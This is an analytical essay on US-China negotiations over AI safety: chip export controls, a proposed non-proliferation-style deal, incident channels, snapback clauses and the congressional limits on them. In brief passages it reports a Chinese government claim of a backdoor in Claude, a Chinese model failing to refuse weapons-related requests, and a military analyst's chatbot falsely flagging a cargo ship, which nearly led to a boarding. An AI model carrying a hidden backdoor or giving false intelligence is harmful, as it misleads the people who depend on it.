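Mallaby thinks deterrence could stop China from using powerful AI against the United States, as it worked with the Soviet Union, but that Washington needs China's help to stop criminals or terrorists from using a powerful open-weight model. He proposes an equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. Both governments would review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and neither would allow powerful open-weight models. Other countries would have to follow, because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. In return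 they would get access to AI, as countries without nuclear weapons got access to civilian nuclear power.

He calls looser chip controls a possible "sweetener" for this deal. He estimates that the controls have left China only about six months behind, so Washington would give up little by relaxing them.

Mallaby acknowledges his doubts. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School told him that the nuclear comparison is weak, because a reactor looks different from a bomb, while the same AI model can serve harmless and harmful purposes. Thirty conversations, many with academics and companies, are also weak evidence of what Xi would sign.

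McGuire put the main objection to him in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, arguing that no government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so the United States should not have to give China anything in return for helping to prevent it. If Washington gave China chips and China then caught up, the United States would also have less power to make Beijing keep the deal.

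Mallaby has a good answer to the first point. Beijing might ban a dangerous model at home but let its companies release it abroad, because attacks on Western networks could suit China. Self-interest would then not be enough to make Beijing stop such releases, and Washington might have to offer something in return for a ban on them. His answer to the second point is weaker. He notes only that Washington made nuclear agreements with Soviet leaders it did not trust either.

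The offer may also be worth little to Beijing, which has been rejecting H200 chips. MacCarthy thinks Chinese officials would rather put up with weaker chips for a time than depend on the United States permanently (*Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, 2026).

Chatham House criticises both tightening and trading. It argues that developers will find a way around any single control, and that two administrations have been wrong to treat chips as something to withhold or trade. It prefers several layered controls: limits on the compute used in training, restrictions on who may send which queries to a model, and identity checks for cloud customers. Getting around all three would be harder than smuggling chips. But the last two would do little about a Chinese model running on Chinese chips in China, and all three need allies to apply the same rules.

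Its case against bargaining is weaker than its case against relying on chip controls alone. Even if some chips get past the controls, computing is still scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies, so lifting the controls could be worth something to them.

### Keep safety talks separate

Under the approach Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each government would reduce the risks from its own models for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would help each side learn better methods and see what the other was doing. Without that information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race. The talks would not require either side to trust the other's intentions, and he would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

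In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a colleague of Sheehan's at Carnegie, also rejects any deal that trades chips for safety. Singer thinks talks have become more useful since 2024 because China now invests more in safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Washington had announced no concessions on chips in return for this work.

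The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is a precedent for this approach. Brookings points out that neither government's promise depended on the other's, and that they negotiated only when and how to announce the promises. The same article advises Washington not to use the talks to press China on open-source models, as Mallaby's agreement would, because Beijing would see such pressure as a way to hold back its AI industry.

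Separate efforts work best where each country would suffer from its own carelessness. They protect less when the harm falls on other countries, as in Mallaby's example of a model banned only at home, or when one side could gain by cheating. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

A survey by Kimmel, a former American diplomat, suggests that even modest talks will be difficult. Seven former US officials and six people involved in AI safety or unofficial dialogues rated 12 possible topics. The former officials considered only two more than 50 per cent feasible: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample was tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials had negotiated with China. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks that already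 cover them.

That may be hard to do in practice, since Bessent and He Lifeng run both sets of talks.

### Does pressure damage the talks?

Domino Theory quotes the consultant Paul Triolo's warning that publicly portraying Chinese AI as reliant on "illicit extraction, loopholes, and authoritarian ambition" will make technical safety talks harder. Triolo adds that Anthropic does not explain how such talks would survive the diplomatic damage.

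Chinese reactions in 2026 give this warning some support. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the company's memo "inexplicably ill-timed" because it came out while Trump was in Beijing. On 22 June China placed ten American entities, including the rare earth company MP Materials, on an export control list. It also barred 46 American companies from government purchasing in response to the Pentagon designating Chinese technology companies as linked to the military, according to the Chinese news site Guancha.

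The mistrust also extends to AI models. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre, reports that American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese government database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its internal use. The centre fears that a cycle of such measures could undermine the AI dialogue.

Tightening chip controls has not ended the dialogue so far. Officials discussed AI in September, after the June blacklists, and Xi discussed it with Trump on the day the remote access rule took effect. McGuire argues that rivals can cooperate on safety while they compete, citing quiet American contacts with Moscow about locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code.

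However, Triolo's warning is about the quality of technical exchanges, which the public cannot see. Poor exchanges would not prove him right, because chip controls are not the only obstacle. Asia Society, in a briefing that draws on Triolo's work, finds that neither government has an agency with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. It expects the process to take at least one to two years. Triolo's view would become more convincing if Chinese technical experts attended meetings regularly, then stopped attending or said less after a new chip restriction.

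### Would a weaker China bargain or race harder?

McGuire's plan depends on China wanting limits once it falls far enough behind. China was behind in 2024 and 2026 and agreed to talk both times, but did not accept a limit on what its models could do.

Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent for getting China to accept limits while it is weaker. Kimmel says China seems to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating from behind, and considers this the closer parallel to AI. China also signed the nuclear test ban only after finishing the tests it wanted. By McGuire's own account, Chinese strategists believe that Soviet concessions helped bring down the Soviet Union. If so, they are unlikely to conclude that a weaker power should accept limits.

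Beijing has so far responded to the chip controls by building more of its own technology. In an interview with AI Proem, Triolo described a broad Chinese effort across chips, tools, memory and software. Lawfare argues that tighter controls also align Chinese AI companies more closely with their government, which could leave fewer of them willing to argue for restraint.

The evidence suggests that China responds to chip controls by racing, but it comes from a period when China was only months behind and could reasonably hope to catch up. McGuire predicts what China would do after losing that hope. If the gap passed a year and Chinese officials began to propose mutual limits or offered inspections of data centres, sceptics should take his theory much more seriously. If they instead left the talks and cut off rare earths, Washington would have widened its lead but made the race more dangerous.

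### Is safety work done as a concession worth having?

Mallaby's main request is that companies keep the parameters of dangerous models private. Sheehan's warning about half-hearted favours applies less to this request, because outsiders can see whether a company has published them.

Chinese companies are doing some safety work without trade concessions in return. In a September column republished by Jewish World Review, Catherine Thorbecke wrote that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluations alongside a release in the past year. Anthropic counted three of 13, but the two counts cover different companies and may use different standards, so they do not establish a trend. Safety results are also uneven. Anthropic cites an independent assessment in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear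 weapons far more often than American models did.

Self-interest may also limit open-weight releases. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that he was unsure how much longer the company could keep its models open. If Beijing kept dangerous models from users abroad as well as in China, Washington would not need to offer chips in exchange for that restriction. The case for offering them would be stronger if Chinese companies kept publishing models that failed tests of whether they help with biological weapons. Sheehan's objection would still apply to research and testing.

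### Can the United States widen its lead?

Supporters of tighter controls expect the shortage of chips to hurt China more each year. The most advanced models need ever more computing power, which also lets developers run more experiments and find better algorithms. McGuire says that under Huawei's own plans, its best chip will go from about five times worse than Nvidia's to 17 times worse in two years. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might be unable to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

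But McGuire acknowledges that distillation becomes more useful as American models improve, because Chinese developers can learn from better answers. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* concludes that the controls have slowed China's progress but are "only postponing the inevitable". An earlier Brookings article notes that the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5, a model with similar coding abilities, entirely on Chinese chips.

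The controls did not fully block China's access to advanced chips, so its small lag behind the United States after four years of controls is weak evidence against McGuire's position. He told Mallaby in the podcast that DeepSeek could legally have trained its next model entirely on American cloud services.

The remote access rule is therefore the best test so far. If Washington enforces it and the best Chinese models are more than a year behind by the end of 2027, Mallaby's claim that the controls achieve little will look wrong. If the gap is still about six months, McGuire's target will look unachievable. Observers would need to measure the gap the same way throughout, because McGuire and Mallaby already disagree about its current size.

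### How much time is there?

Anthropic expects transformative AI systems by 2028. If that is right, a lead of a year or two could cover the most important period, and it matters less that controls help Huawei in the long run. Ding expects AI to take a decade or more to change the balance of power, citing the decades armed forces took to make full use of electricity. If he is right, Washington has more reason to worry about creating a Chinese chip industry it cannot influence.

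The Brookings article also argued that controls make less sense if superintelligence is not close, and that building ever larger models was becoming less promising. Progress in 2026 is evidence against the second claim. Singer notes that models such as Mythos have found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Ding's argument about slow adoption could still be right for armies and factories, but hackers can use a new model immediately.

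A short timetable also creates a problem for McGuire, because a lead takes time to grow. Suppose each month Chinese developers cover half the ground that American developers covered in a month when they were at the same stage. The lead then grows by half a month every month:

> months needed = extra months of lead ÷ (1 − Chinese pace as a share of the earlier American pace)

If the lead grew by half a month every month, starting with the November rule, it would go from eight months to 18 in 20 months, by about July 2028. It would reach 24 months by about July 2029. Even if Chinese progress stopped, the lead could not reach 18 months before September 2027, and negotiations on limits would begin only after that. On Anthropic's timetable, tighter controls could still give American developers more time for testing, but they would probably come too late to produce an agreement with China before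 the systems it was meant to govern arrive.

Mallaby gave an even shorter timetable in May, when he thought Chinese developers might have a model like Mythos within about six months. McGuire would reply that slowing China also delays the best open-weight models, since most of them are Chinese. If a Chinese developer released an open-weight model with Mythos's hacking abilities, that would show the delay had been too short, and Washington would then find it hard to wait two years before negotiating over the next such model.

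Congress may settle part of the argument first. According to MacCarthy, tighter controls have gained support because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over relationships that included one with an alleged Chinese spy. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and require companies to track where their chips go. The leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives appear to support such measures. If they became law, Beijing would have less reason to expect the controls to end soon, but a president who wanted to offer chips for a safety agreement might need Congress to approve the sale.

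## What exchange of trade terms for AI commitments could hold?

A small exchange of tariff relief for an incident channel that both governments staff and test is the most likely to hold. Trading chip licences for limits on open-weight models might work if Beijing wanted the chips. Broadly easing export controls in return for a cap on training would probably fail, because each shipment of chips would make the cap harder to enforce and no American president could deliver the deal alone.

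### When would China sign, and when would it comply?

A government can gain from signing an agreement and gain even more from breaking it secretly, so a deal has to pass two tests:

> China signs if: safety benefit + trade gain > cost of the limit
>
> China complies if: chance of detection × loss on detection > gain from cheating

Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that a limit on AI costs China $10 billion a year. The United States keeps to the same limit, and the added safety is worth $4 billion to China. Trade relief is worth another $10 billion. China gains $14 billion at a cost of $10 billion, so it signs.

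If China then secretly ignores the limit, it saves the whole 10. If the Americans find out, they end the deal and China loses the 14. With a 60 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is 8.4, which is less than 10, so China signs and then cheats. Each of the other rows changes one number:

| Case | Gains from the deal | Cost of the limit | Chance of detection | Expected loss from cheating | Result |
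|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 | 10 | 60% | 8.4 | Signs, then cheats |
| Narrower demand | 14 | **6** | 60% | 8.4 | Signs and complies |
| Better verification | 14 | 10 | **80%** | 11.2 | Signs and complies |
| China makes more of its own chips | **9** | 10 | 60% | 5.4 | Doesn't sign |

Complying with an agreement is harder than signing it, unless violations are certain to be detected. This fits China's 2015 promise on hacking, which it made quickly but seems not to have kept.

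A deal can also stop working without anyone changing its terms. China loses 6 by meeting the narrower demand, so it complies only while trade relief is worth more than 6. If better Chinese chips cut the value of American ones from 10 to 5, China would still have reason to stay in the agreement, but it would gain by cheating.

Washington could add a penalty beyond ending the deal. With the example's starting values, a loss of 17 on detection would be enough to make China comply, so the extra penalty would have to be worth about 3. But China could respond by restricting rare earth exports. The example also leaves out the military advantage a country might gain by cheating.

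The same tests apply to the United States. It would have to believe that Chinese limits were worth what it gave up, and it would also be tempted to cheat. China would hold the United States to the deal mainly through rare earth export licences.

### How snapback works, and what to give first

A snapback clause restores suspended penalties automatically if a party breaks its commitments. The best-known example is in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party could complain to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but China and Russia refused to recognise them.

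The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Chinese negotiators will therefore want protection against an American president who restores penalties even though China has not broken the agreement. One option is a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, in which technical experts from both sides examine the evidence before any terms change.

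A simpler method is to let trade relief expire unless both governments renew it, as the current truce does. Neither side then has to prove a breach in public or reveal what its spies know. But every renewal gives both sides a chance to demand something new.

Snapback works only if the benefit can be withdrawn. A government can restore a suspended tariff within days, and a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer at once. Washington cannot take back a chip or a chipmaking machine once it has reached China, although the seller can refuse to service the machine. It would therefore make sense for Washington to offer tariff relief and rented computing power first, then chips licensed in small batches, and chipmaking equipment last.

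### Three possible packages

Neither government has proposed the packages below. Their details are suggestions, but each uses things that one side has and the other wants.

| | Incident channel and testing | Open-weight models | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington gives | Suspension of some tariffs | Licences for chips such as the H200 | Newer chips, more rented computing power, later some equipment |
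| Beijing gives | A staffed line and an exchange of test methods | A ban on publishing models that fail agreed tests | A training cap, a chip register and inspections |
| Beijing would ask of the US | The same duty to report | The same ban, and no hidden functions in chips | The same cap and inspections, perhaps a limit on total compute |
| First step | Both name an office and complete a test call | Both try the agreed tests on existing models | Both declare their large data centres and open one |
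| Snapback trigger | Two missed test calls in a row | A failing model published without a penalty, or missing chips | A refused inspection or a large undeclared site |

The $30 billion of tariff cuts recommended in September would be awkward to trade for a working channel on AI, because the two governments announced them without a condition on AI. If Washington added one now, Beijing could say it was demanding more for a settled deal. A second round of cuts, or a longer truce after 10 January, would avoid that problem.

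The two sides could name their offices and make a test call in the first month, then agree on a list of incidents. After that, Washington would suspend half the tariffs in the package, and China would cut its own tariffs on American goods. Washington would suspend the other half once experts had exchanged methods of testing for one danger, such as hacking.

The snapback trigger should be missed calls, which nobody can dispute, rather than unreported incidents, because the governments would argue about what counted as an incident. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report that, in the spring, an American military analyst's chatbot wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst stopped it. China would want to hear about such an error, but the Pentagon might say that nothing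 had happened or that the operation was secret. Huxiu adds that the two sides have not settled who decides what is a serious threat to national security, and that Beijing objects to a definition set by one side.

China may accept this package without trade concessions. China Focus argues that a notification channel would be "self-enforcing", because both countries are vulnerable to the same accidents. In the terms of the example, if the channel's drawbacks for China came to 1 and its safety benefit to 2, China would sign without any trade gain. Tariff relief could still create a deadline, which the September agreement lacks.

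The most likely failure is that a dispute over soybeans or steel shuts down the channel. To prevent this, the agreement should let tariffs return if the channel stops working, but keep the channel open if tariffs return for any other reason. Each side could also keep answering test calls without ever reporting anything real. That would not trigger the return of tariffs, so the tariff relief should be modest.

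Washington could license chips to China in exchange for limits on open-weight models. China would require its developers to test each powerful model before publishing its parameters, and to withhold any model that failed jointly agreed tests for help with biological weapons or serious hacking. This ban would have to protect users abroad as well as in China. Washington would license the chips to named data centres in small quarterly batches, approving each batch only if the ban had held during the previous quarter.

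Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to check the location of chips that would suit this deal. The seller asks a customer at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which the customer can't do if it has smuggled them elsewhere. They rate this method as highly effective but fairly intrusive. Because the US agency that enforces export controls is short of money and staff, Avellar and Grunewald would let companies and accredited auditors do much of the checking.

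Beijing complained about the H20, so it would want to examine any tracking feature before accepting it. It would also expect American developers to obey the same publishing rule. Washington might struggle to ensure this, because American export controls generally exempt openly published technology. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, which developers could challenge as a limit on free speech.

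This package is most likely to fail at the start, because Beijing has been refusing H200s. Washington has already licensed the chips in Hong Kong, so it can't offer them again. Licences for overseas data centres would be a better offer, and Washington could withdraw them quickly. If the deal did begin, its weak point would be the first dispute over a model, because the model would already be public by the time Washington stopped the next batch of chips.

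Washington could broadly ease its controls in return for a cap on training. Both countries would promise not to train a model with more than an agreed amount of computation, such as 10²⁷ operations. They would first declare their large data centres, and each would open one commercial site to inspectors. The cap would take effect once both had a working chip register. Washington would then ease its controls in stages, starting with rented computing power.

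American developers are ahead, so they would reach an equal cap first and then have to wait while Chinese developers caught up. That might appeal to Beijing, but it would put off a US administration whose main aim is to stay ahead. American companies could also use their much larger stock of chips to run more experiments and more copies of each permitted model, so Beijing would probably ask for a limit on total compute as well. The armed forces of both countries would also want exemptions.

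Supplying chips to China would also undermine the agreement. Each chip would make China less dependent on later shipments and make a secret training run easier. Washington would lose leverage as China's possible gain from cheating grew. Delivering the chips in small batches would slow this but not stop it. If this package survived American politics, it would probably fail after a year or two of deliveries, when China had the chips and inspectors first asked to enter a site that China considered military.

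### What can an American president deliver?

The president can still offer tariff relief, but tariff threats have become harder to make. After the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, Trump turned to a law that allows tariffs for only 150 days, and the new tariffs expired on 24 July. In *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, Wiseman (2026) identifies Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 as the more durable option. It allows tariffs on countries the government finds to be trading unfairly, and Trump used it against China in his first term.

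Section 301 fits an AI deal badly because refusing to test AI models is not obviously an unfair trade practice. Washington would do better to suspend a tariff that already rests on a trade finding than to cancel it and hope to impose a new one over AI. The finding would stay in place, so the tariff could return quickly. Washington similarly suspended port fees on Chinese ships for a year after the Busan summit.

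Importers may still challenge tariffs in court, and if a court cancels a tariff that Washington has promised to suspend, China gets the relief without having to do anything in return. Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* reports that the trade court also ruled against the 150-day tariffs, and that the government's opponents were defending that ruling on appeal. News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026) reports that a spice importer and a watch seller then challenged newer duties on goods from dozens of countries, arguing that the government did not properly establish the forced labour cases behind them.

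Export control law has given the president more freedom. The Commerce Department can grant or refuse a chip licence, or attach conditions such as location checks, without a vote in Congress. Just Security points out that the 2018 export control law forbids fees for considering licences, so the department may not sell them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Washington still considers H200 sales case by case, so the president could start the open-weight package alone, at least for now.

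Congress is about to reduce that freedom. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which the House could pass within days. It contains three measures on chips:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to be able to tell whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere forbidden.
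- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Last year Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the defence bill, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). Nvidia's position is much weaker now that lawmakers are investigating its links to Megaspeed. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing objected to the three measures in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains.

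The bill would limit what American negotiators could offer. If it became law in December, Trump could not sell Blackwell chips to China before about June 2028, seven months before his term ends. That alone would postpone most of the training package. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports McGuire's reading that the Commerce Department would also have to require licences for remote access to AI chips. Trump could still grant these licences but could not trade away the requirement. The bill would also ban Chinese vehicles until at least 2042, so negotiators could not offer access for Chinese electric cars either.

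A president can sometimes bargain harder when Congress limits his freedom, because he can tell the other side that Congress will accept nothing less. But Beijing must also believe that he can deliver what he offers. A bill that gives Congress power over chip exports makes his refusals more credible, but it also gives Beijing more reason to doubt his offers.

The Chip Security Act would help the open-weight package by making location checks a normal condition of buying American chips, so Beijing would not have to accept them as a special demand on China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that the company could build the necessary tracking. Nvidia's industry association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially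 infeasible".

The checks might be weak, though. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and let it choose among options that included "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that regular inspections give smugglers time to prepare. The alleged staging in the Super Micro case supports this objection. The department could address it by making the visits random.

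### Would the Senate have to agree?

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 attend, so even one with majority support could fail. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. The incident package would not need a vote, because the president could make it a political commitment, like the one Biden made in Lima, and suspend the tariffs under existing law.

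The training package, by contrast, might well need a treaty or a new act of Congress. A US arms control law requires one or the other before the executive can commit the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way, and that could include a cap on the most powerful AI models, especially if it covered military systems. Ordinary legislation needs fewer votes than a treaty, but it would still have to get through a Congress that is now tightening the controls the deal would ease.

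A president can make a political commitment without Congress, but the next president can drop it on the first day in office, as Trump did with the Paris Agreement. That risk gives China less reason to make a major concession in return. The risk of reversal matters little for an incident line, which costs almost nothing to build, but it matters a great deal for a training cap. In the example, a 50 per cent chance that trade relief ends in January 2029 could be enough to stop China from signing.

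### The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan

Allies would have to help with any deal on chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands and Japan control export licenses for their own companies' machines, and factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips. Washington would need these governments to act together in easing their controls and in restoring them if China cheated.

The MATCH Act is making that kind of cooperation harder. The version introduced in April would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). McGuire told Reuters that the December text is softer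 than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies are currently allowed to sell to China.

Allies also have reason to fear that Washington will trade away the controls it asks them to adopt. Just Security warned in 2025 that this expectation would make them even more reluctant to follow. A Dutch minister who had cost ASML billions in sales would look foolish if an American president then licensed similar machines to China in exchange for an AI agreement. Chatham House finds that changes in American policy have already made planning very uncertain for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Washington would therefore have to consult these governments before offering China any equipment, and agree with them in writing on what would restore the old rules.

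Japan also worries that if it helped to enforce snapback, China could restrict rare earth exports to Japan again, as it did during a dispute in 2010. Japan would probably want the deal to protect its own supplies.

Taiwan's position is the most delicate. Beijing claims the island and would not sign an agreement alongside its government. Taiwan could instead pass matching rules, and TSMC, as a company, could supply data for a chip register. But Taiwanese leaders would fear that a broad deal between Washington and Beijing might include concessions on Taiwan's security. They would have good reason to cooperate slowly until they knew the terms.

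The incident package avoids all of this because it needs nothing from any ally. The open-weight package needs help from Malaysia, Singapore and other countries that host data centres, but not from the equipment makers.

### What could the European Union do by itself?

The EU has considerable trade leverage because it is a large market for Chinese goods, and it could also use access to ASML's machines and repairs. But the Dutch government decides on ASML's licences and shows no sign of wanting to restrict sales to obtain an AI commitment. It is trying to protect those sales and has taken its opposition to the US MATCH Act to Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. If the act passed in its original form, the EU would lose much of its ability to make its own offer, because Washington could block the machines anyway.

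Europe's AI law is easier to use. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and can order it to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. A Chinese company that sells access to its models in Europe would have to take these powers seriously. One that only publishes open-weight models may earn little there, and Europeans could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

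A wider European threat, such as a tariff on all Chinese goods until Beijing regulated its AI developers, would risk China stopping rare earth shipments to European carmakers. It would also be hard to justify unless Europe demanded the same of the United States. The EU could more plausibly offer Chinese developers quick approval in Europe if they passed a test that American developers also had to pass, and it could do this without waiting for the United States.
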